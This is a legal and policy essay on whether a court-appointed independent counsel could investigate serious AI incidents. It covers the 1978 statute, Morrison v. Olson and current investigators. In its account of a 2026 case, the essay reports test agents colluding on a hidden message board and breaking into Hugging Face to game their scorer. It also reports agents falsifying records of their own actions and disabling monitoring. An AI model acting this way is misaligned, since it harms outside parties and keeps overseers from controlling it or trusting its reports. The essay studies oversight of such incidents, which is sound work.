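# An Independent Counsel for Serious AI Incidents: Morrison v. Olson, Removal for Cause and the Lapse of the 1978 Law

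## The independent counsel and the case for using one on AI incidents

An independent counsel was a US federal prosecutor appointed by a panel of three judges, usually to investigate senior executive branch officials. The Attorney General could dismiss the counsel only for cause. The office existed from 1978 to 1999, apart from a gap of about eighteen months in the 1990s. Congress created it because an Attorney General who serves the President has a conflict of interest when the suspect is the President or a close colleague.

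A related problem now arises with AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a serious AI incident, an event in which a developer's AI system causes or nearly causes large-scale harm, or escapes the developer's control. The outsiders who examined it apparently did so with OpenAI's permission. A prosecutor with the old independent counsel's powers would not have needed permission, which is the main attraction of reviving the office for AI.

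### From Watergate to the 1978 law

In 1972 burglars broke into the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate complex in Washington, and suspicion soon reached senior members of President Richard Nixon's administration. To win Senate confirmation as Attorney General in 1973, Elliot Richardson promised the senators an independent prosecutor. Once in office he appointed Archibald Cox, a Harvard law professor. Under a Justice Department regulation, the Attorney General would not "countermand or interfere with" Cox's decisions, as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Independent Counsel Law Expiration and the Appointment of "Special Counsels"* (2002).

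Cox subpoenaed Nixon's secret recordings of White House conversations, and a court of appeals told Nixon to comply. In October 1973 Nixon ordered the Justice Department to fire Cox. Richardson resigned rather than do it. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left office, and the next official in line, Solicitor General Robert Bork, carried out the order. Public outcry led Bork to name a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, within weeks. A federal district court held the firing illegal, but by then Jaworski had the job. Nixon resigned in August 1974.

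The investigation outlasted the President because the public was furious and two officials gave up their posts, and Congress did not want to depend on that happening again. Cox's protection had come from a regulation that the executive branch had written for itself. In 1978 Congress put the protection into a statute, Title VI of the Ethics in Government Act ("the 1978 law", with its later amendments).

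The version of the statute that Congress passed as the *Independent Counsel Reauthorization Act of 1987* worked roughly as follows. When the Attorney General asked for an independent counsel, a panel of three federal judges called the Special Division chose one and defined what the counsel could investigate. Within those limits, the counsel had the full investigative and prosecutorial powers of the Justice Department. Short of impeachment, only the Attorney General could remove the counsel, and only for good cause, disability or some other condition that substantially impaired the counsel's work. A dismissed counsel could sue to get the job back. The counsel also reported to Congress and had to tell the House of Representatives about any substantial and credible information that might justify an impeachment.

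The law of October 26, 1978, had a sunset clause, so it would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. In 1981 the Senate Subcommittee on Oversight of Government Management recommended keeping it, with significant amendments, because it guarded against both actual and perceived conflicts of interest. Congress renewed it on January 3, 1983, changing the official's title from "special prosecutor" to "independent counsel", and renewed it again on December 15, 1987. The law lapsed on December 15, 1992, amid complaints about a long and expensive inquiry into the Reagan administration's arms sales to Iran.

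The law took effect again on June 30, 1994, largely because of the Whitewater affair, which involved allegations about President Bill Clinton's past land dealings in Arkansas. In his *Statement on Signing the Independent Counsel Reauthorization Act of 1994*, Clinton called the law "a foundation stone" of trust between government and citizens. The revived office went on to investigate him for years. The law expired on June 30, 1999, after contentious investigations of administrations of both parties. By the Congressional Research Service's count, the judges had appointed 20 counsels under it. Counsels with open cases could finish them, but the judges could not appoint new ones.

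The special counsels in the news since then hold a different office. The Attorney General appoints them under Justice Department regulations issued in 1999, decides what they may investigate and can overrule their decisions. This restores much of the conflict of interest the 1978 law was meant to remove.

### Officers, removal and executive power

Whether Congress could create such an office again depends on the meaning of a few constitutional terms. One is executive power, the power to carry out and enforce the law, which Article II of the Constitution vests in the President. *Independent Counsels, Special Prosecutors, Special Counsels, and the Role of Congress* (2013), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that every federal criminal prosecution is an executive function, whoever the defendant is. A prosecutor whom the President cannot control therefore poses a constitutional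 problem that a congressional committee with its own investigators does not.

The Constitution also distinguishes officials by how they are appointed. The President must appoint principal officers, who are senior officials such as the Attorney General, with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the President alone, a department head or a court appoint inferior officers, who are lesser officials. In 1997, for example, the Supreme Court classed the judges of the Coast Guard's criminal appeals court as inferior officers. Since judges cannot appoint a principal officer, the independent counsel was lawful only if the counsel was an inferior officer, despite having nearly all the Attorney General's powers within a case.

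Removal for cause means that a superior may dismiss an official only for reasons the law allows. Under the regulation in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the Attorney General may remove a special counsel only for misconduct, dereliction of duty, incapacity, conflict of interest or other good cause, and must give the specific reason in writing. The strength of this protection depends on the rule's wording. The 1978 law originally required "extraordinary impropriety", and Congress lowered this to "good cause" in 1983, according to the notes to the US Code that CustomsMobile reprints.

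Removal at will is dismissal for any reason or none. Members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, have been removable at will since June 2026. Their statute allows a President to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but President Donald Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter on purely political grounds, as Root describes in *Trump, Scalia, and the Unitary Executive* (2026). The Supreme Court ruled for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

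### What people have asked for, and what they have not

Nobody appears to have proposed a court-appointed prosecutor for AI incidents. A coalition of AI policy and safety groups wrote to the Trump administration seeking an independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach, supported by outside auditors, as MacKenzie reported in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. Dozens of public-interest groups and academics took their request for an inquiry to Congress instead, according to the trade news site FedScoop.

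The most developed proposal came from Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. In a *Guardian* article that the news site Common Dreams summarised in *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026), they called for a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The new body could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR, the nonprofit evaluator that had studied the breach. It would conduct safety investigations, which look for the cause of a failure in order to prevent another. This is quite different from a prosecutor's work because a safety investigation does not assign guilt.

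The case for an AI independent counsel is therefore a reconstruction. It combines current complaints about who gets to investigate developers with the reasoning behind the 1978 law, and no single advocate has put it forward in this form. It needs five premises:

1. No existing investigator has both the legal power to examine a serious AI incident and enough distance from the developer and the White House.
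2. Appointment by judges and protection from removal supply that distance.
3. The Constitution allows an office with both features.
4. Congress can contain the office's cost and the risk of abuse.
5. A prosecutor's inquiry finds out what the public needs to know about a technical failure.

The first premise has some support, but less than it may seem. Outside evaluators lack legal power. The Council on Foreign Relations notes in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that developers grant access to their models at their own discretion and under non-disclosure agreements. Arnold, in the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center*, said that voluntary reports from the companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold and Llerena also complain that no government agency is equipped for the job, but they mean that agencies lack a mandate and technical expertise, which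 could be true even if every agency were fully independent of the President.

The White House may also have a stake in the outcome. A damaging finding could embarrass an administration that buys the developer's models or is counting on the industry for economic growth, while one that has quarrelled with the developer might welcome it. In both cases the public would have reason to doubt an inquiry that the President could stop or steer. A Lawfare article on AI regulation concludes that any agency supervising AI will be open to political control, because the Supreme Court's recent turn lets the President remove the heads of independent agencies at will. This supports the first premise, since it leaves fewer independent investigators, but it weakens the third, because the same reasoning may well apply to a prosecutor protected from removal.

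The 1978 law relied on judges and job protection to make a counsel independent. Its "fundamental purpose", according to Clinton's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1994), was to avoid conflicts of interest in investigating senior members of the executive branch, whereas an AI developer is a private company. From 1983, a catch-all clause let the Attorney General seek an independent counsel for anyone, inside the administration or not, if the Justice Department would have a personal, financial or political conflict of interest in handling the case. A developer's chief executive with close ties to the President could have qualified. However, the Attorney General, a member of the President's cabinet, first had to recognise the conflict and request a counsel, and no court could review that decision.

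A counsel whom the President cannot easily fire may still depend on the AI industry for technical help. The Council on Foreign Relations says that the expertise needed to test the most capable models has increasingly moved into private companies. The counsel's technical staff might therefore come from the developer's former employees or from its competitors. The 1987 version of the law restricted the legal work that counsels and their staff could take on during and after an investigation. But those rules were mostly about lawyers representing people involved in a case, and it is not clear that they would cover an engineer with shares in a rival company.

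The Supreme Court upheld the 1978 law by seven votes to one in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), so the constitutional premise once looked secure. It had begun to look weaker well before *Trump v. Slaughter* in 2026. In *Special Counsel Investigations* (2019), the Congressional Research Service noted that the Court had declined to apply *Morrison*'s standard in later cases on related issues, and described the status of any similar statute as open to debate. If the premise fails, Congress could still create an investigator for AI incidents, but it would have to give up the protection from removal, or perhaps the power to prosecute.

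Congress has already tried to limit the office's cost and misuse. The *Independent Counsel Reauthorization Act of 1994* required each counsel to have an employee certify that spending was reasonable and lawful, and to send Congress an annual report detailed enough to justify the spending. The Special Division also had to consider at regular intervals whether to close each office. Congress still let the law expire when its new five-year term ended. Part of the difficulty is inherent in the design, because any official given the power to restrain a counsel could also use it to protect a suspect.

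History gives the least support to the premise about technical failures, because the 1978 law was not designed to explain failures. A case under it began with information that someone might have broken federal criminal law, but an AI incident need not involve a crime. Agents can escape a test environment because a network was badly configured or because their training rewarded behaviour that nobody intended, and a prosecutor who found only that might have no one to charge. The counsel did have powers that an AI investigator would want, including subpoenas, security clearances and the freedom to hire consultants. If these were not enough to explain why the agents escaped, someone else would have to find out, though the office might still be worth having for cases where executives had lied or destroyed evidence.

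## Who can investigate a serious AI incident at a developer today

The first premise is that no existing investigator has both legal power and enough independence from the developer and the White House. The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of this because many people have tried to investigate the break-in.

### The break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each AI agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later took part in an attack on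 Hugging Face that lasted several days. Most of the 700 ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, since an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's targets could not be breached through the specified weakness. These agents looked for ways to cheat, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, though the investigators found only small-scale examples.

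Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, according to Representative Casar's office (2026), which led House Democrats' questioning of OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on July 21.

### OpenAI and the researchers it invited

OpenAI was well placed to run its own investigation because it held the records, employed the people who ran the test and did not need anyone's permission. It presented technical findings at the Black Hat security conference on August 6 and published a longer report on August 26.

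But OpenAI was also investigating its own mistakes. Its security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and again on July 5, and it let the tests continue both times, according to a letter from Casar (2026). Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report.

OpenAI also let in three outsiders: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

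The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions in advance, most of them about what the agents did and why. OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13. That left out the message boards agents had been using in training since May and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after July 13. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation. The investigators could therefore explain a good deal about the agents but very little about the decisions of the people in charge of them.

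The investigators' access improved over time. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After they pointed out gaps, it supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators traced a sample of messages back to these transcripts and concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run new experiments on the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

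Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that had itself played a small part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from what Wijk and colleagues published, apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had contained more than 100. They said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

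More worryingly, they acknowledge in a footnote to their report that their work might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing the problem. But an investigator with a legal right to the evidence would have had much less reason to worry about being invited back.

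In the more complete inquiry METR has described, investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes addressed the cause. This could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, and the developer would still have to agree to it.

### Congress

Congress can compel evidence, but most of the members who questioned OpenAI could not use that power. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing on July 31. On August 10, a group of House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent the company 23 questions and asked for answers within two weeks. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that Democrats were in the minority and that only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make AI executives testify under oath.

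OpenAI replied on August 31, a week late. Casar called the response insufficient because it pointed to already public reports and did not include the agents' logs. OpenAI had not said how many times its models had gained unauthorised internet access, or whether monitoring systems had been off during earlier tests, as news reports had alleged. It also had not said whether it had shared information with law enforcement.

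Hawley was in a stronger position because he belongs to the Senate majority and chairs the subcommittee on disaster management. He opened an investigation in September and gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over a wide range of documents. He also accused the company of giving METR's team too little information, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). In a separate letter, Senator Blumenthal (2026) objected to OpenAI's reported restrictions on independent auditing. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models.

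OpenAI replied publicly that it had already conducted "an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The company does not appear to have published answers to Hawley's 16 questions.

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on September 30. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to appear. A committee can subpoena someone who refuses, if enough of its members are willing. The senators instead heard about the attack from METR's president, Chris Painter, whose colleagues had seen only what OpenAI agreed to show them, so the hearing still depended indirectly on OpenAI's consent.

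The day before the hearing, Toh (2026) addressed this question in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Toh's main point was that the government must evaluate systemic failures with a view to meaningful regulation. Congress is probably better suited to this than to reconstructing a single attack, because it can change the law and call witnesses from several developers, but few of its staff could analyse the agents' transcripts themselves.

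### Prosecutors and state attorneys general

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, according to the article by Arnold and Llerena that Common Dreams summarised. No federal charges appear to have followed so far. Federal prosecutors have the strongest powers of any investigator discussed here, including search warrants and grand jury subpoenas, but they answer to the Attorney General, who answers to the President.

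Whether charges would be possible is unclear. Representative Lieu's office points out that a human who did what the agents did would have committed a felony. But Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told Hawley's subcommittee that criminal statutes traditionally require proof of human intent, which is hard to establish when autonomous software does the hacking.

In early August, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve its records and warned that it might have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's office also issued a subpoena under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. The 16 requests in *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) go well beyond what METR's team could examine. They cover everyone involved in the test, all documents about it, OpenAI's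 safety measures, any other incident in which the company's agents had broken into a computer system, and any notes that its models left for future versions of themselves.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as well (CBS News, 2026, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). On November 16 he sued, arguing that the company misled the public about safety and that its way of developing models is dangerous enough to be a public nuisance under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

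OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Part of Bonta's case rests on OpenAI's own publications, including its disclosure in October that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. If a developer's voluntary disclosures become evidence against it, other developers may disclose less, which could make future inquiries harder.

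The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has brought a separate suit under California's computer-access law. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Ohm thinks existing laws on negligence, product liability and deceptive practices may also apply to incidents like this one, but expects "a lot of confusing case law" before the courts settle how those laws apply.

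The state inquiries seriously weaken the claim that nobody has both legal power and distance. State attorneys general can compel evidence from a developer, and the President cannot dismiss them. Their main weakness is a lack of technical expertise. Alabama's Consumer Interest Division, which issued the state's subpoena, requested documents as single-page image files on CD-ROM, DVD or an external hard drive, though this is probably standard wording. METR's team needed AI agents and large amounts of computing power to get through 1,300 transcripts, and a state office would need something similar. It could hire outside experts, but some of the best depend on good relations with developers.

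Arnold and Llerena's argument that no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate is therefore stronger than the claim about distance. A state can investigate whether OpenAI deceived or endangered the public, but its lawyers need only enough technical evidence to prove their case. The case might also settle before most of the evidence becomes public. Arnold and Llerena want their proposed federal body to open an investigation only when an incident meets clear criteria, and to keep to that incident. The body would protect some confidential information and take priority over other agencies, so a developer would face fewer overlapping inquiries than OpenAI does now.

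### What developers have to report

Most law written specifically for AI incidents covers reporting. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face attack would therefore probably qualify only under a separate category, for models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

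New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Each law lets its state's attorney general sue a developer that fails to comply, but neither creates a specialist body to find out why an incident happened. The subpoenas in the Hugging Face case relied on older, more general powers, such as those under Alabama's consumer protection law.

Of the laws written specifically for AI, the EU's AI Act most clearly lets an official investigate an incident as well as receive a report of it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine developers. The Act covers models on the European market, but it is less clear whether it would apply to a research model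 that OpenAI never meant to release.

The main federal proposal in the US is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The bill is not yet law. It would apply to any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and would require the developer to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so an escape like the one in July would very likely qualify.

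The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. It includes no power to subpoena records or demand documents after an incident. Unless later regulations added more, a developer's report would have to give only the date, the reason the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use of a model. At an event in August that the Institute for Law & AI co-hosted, Arnold called for mandatory reporting "with the ability to investigate serious incidents", an ability the bill would not provide.

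It would also override state laws on incident reporting, including those of California and New York. But states would keep their general laws, so suits like Bonta's could probably continue.

### The executive's conflicts of interest

Even if Congress gave a federal official the power to investigate, the President would probably control that official. Under the FRONTIER bill, for instance, reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce, whom the Secretary could appoint without Senate consent and dismiss at will.

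This is a concern because the White House may have a stake in the outcome, as a customer and promoter of AI developers and sometimes as their opponent. In 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, over the company's limits on military use, and the administration also clashed with it over export controls.

After a quarrel like that, a developer could dismiss even accurate findings by a federal investigator as retaliation. Arnold and Llerena note that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all hacked third parties in separate incidents, so the problem extends beyond one company. The public could reasonably doubt that the Justice Department would treat favoured and unpopular developers alike.

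Nothing made public so far suggests that the White House blocked or steered an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. But in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended an inquiry into a different hack when it dissolved the Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major cyberattacks and was still investigating a breach of US telecommunications companies. The department could dissolve the board by memo because no statute protected it.

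Defenders of the current arrangements could reply that the sources of pressure already check one another. The White House cannot stop California from suing OpenAI. Hawley opened a Senate investigation even though he belongs to the President's party, and the Republican attorneys general of Iowa and Alabama acted before their Democratic counterpart in California filed suit. Private groups can also go to court. Some pressures do align. At Hawley's hearing, Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both worried about falling behind China if the US slowed down, but that did not prevent the hearing.

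This reply seems largely right about OpenAI in 2026, but it is much weaker for incidents that involve the federal government itself. Suppose a developer's agents escaped while working for the Pentagon. Much of the evidence might be classified, and a state attorney general would have great difficulty getting it from a federal department. Congress could try, but most of the people with access would work for the President. Here an independent counsel would add something the states cannot, and the conflict of interest would be close to the one Congress had in mind in 1978.

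### Protecting witnesses

All of these inquiries depend on employees who are willing to talk. The 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to ensure that none of its staff faced "any adverse action" for protected whistleblowing, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. But Alabama's subpoena also orders OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of its model testing.

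In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says OpenAI objected to the manner of communicating with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

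Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Developers are entitled to protect some secrets, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule while raising a real concern. An investigator who could subpoena the messages and question both sides under oath would have a much better chance of settling the matter. Meanwhile, the dispute may deter other witnesses, whichever account is correct. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety.

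The law gives such witnesses only partial protection. SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It does not mention reports to private evaluators such as METR, and the FRONTIER bill has no whistleblower protections. An OpenAI employee who wants to explain a technical failure is therefore safer talking to a government lawyer than to the outside researchers most likely to understand it.

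## How the independent counsel law worked

The second premise is that appointment by judges and protection from removal would make an investigator of AI incidents independent enough of the White House. The 1978 law did provide these protections, but only after the Attorney General asked for a counsel. Until then, the Attorney General, whom the President had chosen and could dismiss, controlled the case.

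### The information that started a case

Congress rewrote the law in 1987 as sections 591 to 599 of title 28 of the US Code. The people it covered automatically, listed in section 591, included the President and Vice President, cabinet members, senior White House and Justice Department officials, the heads of the CIA and the Internal Revenue Service, and the leaders of the President's campaign committee. The Attorney General had to conduct a preliminary investigation after receiving enough information to justify investigating whether one of them had committed a federal crime other than a minor offence.

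The original threshold was lower, since in 1978 any "specific information" about a crime was enough, however doubtful its source. The first two cases under the law concerned allegations that President Jimmy Carter's chief of staff, Hamilton Jordan, and campaign manager, Tim Kraft, had used cocaine. Neither case led to charges. The Senate Subcommittee on Oversight of Government Management, in *Special Prosecutor Provisions of Ethics in Government Act of 1978* (1981), complained that prosecutors would not have pursued such allegations against private citizens.

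In the *Ethics in Government Act Amendments of 1982* (1983), Congress told the Attorney General to consider the credibility of the source as well as how specific the information was. From 1987, the Attorney General could consider only these two factors. Congress extended the deadline for this check from 15 days to 30 in 1994. An Attorney General who could not decide in time had to open a preliminary investigation. In principle, the Attorney General could stop a case at this first stage only because the tip was vague or unreliable.

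### The preliminary investigation

The Attorney General then had 90 days to decide whether the case deserved further investigation. The judges of the Special Division could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days. During this period, section 592 barred the Attorney General from issuing subpoenas, using a grand jury, plea bargaining or granting immunity. Congress added these limits in 1983. Maskell (1998) explains in *Independent Counsel Provisions*, a Congressional Research Service guide, that they were meant to keep the Attorney General out of substantive decisions about people close to the administration.

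The law's rules for deciding whether to request a counsel would have been awkward in an AI case. The initial check, the preliminary investigation and the extension could together take 180 days. If the clock had started when Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, 2026, the Attorney General might not have had to request a counsel until mid-January 2027. Until then, the Justice Department would have depended largely on what OpenAI chose to hand over, much as METR's team did. A federal prosecutor in an ordinary case could have subpoenaed the records at once. The law also had no special rule requiring suspects to preserve evidence during this period, although destroying it could itself be a crime.

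From 1987, the Attorney General also could not refuse a counsel on the ground that the suspect lacked criminal intent, unless there was "clear and convincing" evidence of that. According to Maskell, Congress expected such refusals to be rare because the Attorney General had so few investigative powers at this stage. After an attack by autonomous software, this rule would usually have left the difficult question of human intent to the counsel. In the Hugging Face case, though, the evidence that no human intended the attack might have met even this test.

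Congress also changed the standard for refusing an independent counsel. Under the 1978 law, the Attorney General could refuse only if the allegation was "so unsubstantiated" that it did not warrant further investigation or prosecution. From 1983, the Attorney General could refuse after finding "no reasonable grounds" to go further. Congress also told the Attorney General to follow the Justice Department's usual policies, so that officials would not be investigated for conduct the department normally ignored.

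A Senate committee later found that the Attorney General had misused the reference to policies. The department had been asking whether a case offered a "reasonable prospect of conviction", a test for bringing charges that is much too demanding for a case nobody has properly investigated. Congress tightened the wording in 1987.

The Attorney General could therefore end a case at this stage by finding no reasonable grounds, but had to apply for a counsel if the deadline passed without a decision.

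### Why a refusal was final

Under section 592, the Special Division had "no power to appoint" a counsel once the Attorney General reported that there were no reasonable grounds. Section 593 allowed the judges to ask for a fuller explanation but not to overrule the decision. Maskell cites a different clause, section 592(f), as barring courts from reviewing the decision whether to apply for a counsel. But that clause covers only a decision "to apply", so its main effect was probably to stop suspects from challenging a request for a counsel.

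Private citizens sued to force the Attorney General to seek an independent counsel, but failed. In 1984 a federal judge, Harold Greene, ordered Attorney General William French Smith to seek one over allegations about the 1980 presidential campaign. Greene called Smith's handling of the allegations "arbitrary and unlawful", according to Time's *A call for a special prosecutor*. The court of appeals suspended the order and then ruled that the public had no right to bring such a suit.

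Another appeals court reached the same conclusion in *Dellums v. Smith* (1986), even though no one disputed that the allegations were specific and credible, as the opinion in OpenJurist's *In re Inslaw Inc* recounts. People also petitioned the Special Division directly. In 1989 it turned away a man who accused President George H. W. Bush of conspiring to violate his civil rights. The judges held that they had no jurisdiction without a request from the Attorney General, according to the D.C. Circuit's *In re Wallace J. Kaminski* (1992).

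Congress had slightly more influence. Either chamber's Judiciary Committee, or a majority of either party's members on it, could ask the Attorney General to seek a counsel. The Attorney General had to reply within 30 days and give reasons, but did not have to investigate. In 2026 the law would have given House Democrats, as the minority party, the power they lacked to demand a written explanation, but not the power to force the appointment of a counsel.

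Section 591 required the Attorney General to hand these decisions to someone else if the information involved the Attorney General or a person with whom the Attorney General had a personal or financial relationship. It did not mention political loyalty. The decisions went to the next most senior Justice Department official without a conflict of interest of this kind, who would normally also be a presidential appointee.

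According to the Supreme Court's transcript of the argument in *Morrison v. Olson*, the lawyer defending the statute told the justices that the Attorney General decided whether there were grounds to investigate "in his own unreviewable discretion". That is a serious weakness in the second premise, because a President who wanted to protect a favoured developer would not have needed to fire a counsel if a loyal Attorney General never requested one.

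### The judges and the scope of the case

Once the Attorney General applied for an independent counsel, control passed to the Special Division, a panel of three judges whom the Chief Justice chose for two-year terms. According to the Congressional Research Service, one judge had to come from the federal appeals court in Washington, and no two could come from the same court. The judges could not take part in later court proceedings involving the counsel while he or she was in office.

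Section 593 provided that the judges "shall appoint" a counsel when the Attorney General applied for one, so they had no general power to stop the case. In 1998 Labor Secretary Alexis Herman asked the panel, formally the Division for the Purpose of Appointing Independent Counsels, not to appoint a counsel to investigate her. The panel denied her request in *In re Herman*.

The judges could choose anyone who had "appropriate experience", was likely to work promptly and at reasonable cost, and held no other federal office. They had no technical advisers and could have appointed a lawyer who knew nothing about AI. The ban on federal officials would also have ruled out anyone running a government AI testing programme, unless that person resigned first.

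The judges also defined the counsel's jurisdiction, based on the Attorney General's application. It had to include all related matters and any crimes that arose from the investigation itself, such as perjury or the destruction of evidence. But according to Maskell, the Supreme Court held in *Morrison* that the jurisdiction must be "demonstrably related" to the facts behind the Attorney General's request.

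For an AI incident, this would have been much better than a private agreement with the developer. A counsel could have argued that the periods OpenAI put off limits to METR's team were related matters, and if OpenAI had disagreed, a court would have decided the question.

A counsel who wanted to investigate a new matter needed the Attorney General's approval. Section 593 gave the Attorney General 30 days to consider the request and required him to give "great weight" to the counsel's recommendation. If he refused, the Special Division could not expand the case. Alexia Morrison was the counsel investigating whether Theodore Olson, a former Justice Department official, had lied to Congress. She asked the Attorney General to refer allegations against two other people to her, and he refused. The Special Division ruled in 1987 that his refusal was "final and unreviewable", according to PBS's copy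 of the Supreme Court's opinion. However, it interpreted her original authority over Olson fairly broadly.

Until a counsel brought charges, the public might not learn the counsel's name or the subject of the investigation unless the Attorney General asked for disclosure or the judges thought it "in the best interests of justice". Maskell's list of 19 appointments up to March 1998 includes three counsels whose names were still under seal. Secrecy protects innocent people from unproven allegations. The judges could have lifted it after a well-known event like the Hugging Face attack, but they might not have done so after an incident the public had not heard about.

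### Powers, staff and money

Section 594 let the counsel use a grand jury, obtain search warrants, inspect tax returns and seek immunity for witnesses. Immunity might persuade an engineer who feared prosecution to explain what went wrong. The counsel could also challenge in court another agency's decision to withhold evidence on national security grounds, which would have been especially useful after an incident involving the Pentagon's classified records.

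Federal law requires senior Justice Department approval for wiretap applications. The 1978 law left the Attorney General one power over a counsel's methods, which was control of matters that needed the Attorney General's personal action under the wiretap statute. It also required counsels to follow the department's established policies on enforcing the criminal law as far as they thought appropriate. Congress strengthened this duty over time, and by 1994 counsels had to comply unless doing so would be inconsistent with the purposes of the law.

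Once an independent counsel took over a case, section 597 required the Justice Department to suspend its own investigation unless the counsel agreed in writing to let it continue. This prevented a friendly Attorney General from running a rival inquiry. It also meant that if the judges appointed a poor counsel, other federal prosecutors could not easily make up for the mistake. The rule did not apply to states or Congress, so California could have sued OpenAI even while a counsel had the case.

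The counsel could hire staff, and the Justice Department had to provide help on request. But in 1994 Congress limited staff salaries to what comparable jobs paid in the US Attorney's Office in Washington, and capped them all at a senior civil service rate. AI companies pay experienced researchers far more. A counsel might have found a few researchers willing to take a large pay cut, or borrowed technical staff from other agencies, but a law written for AI incidents would probably need a higher limit.

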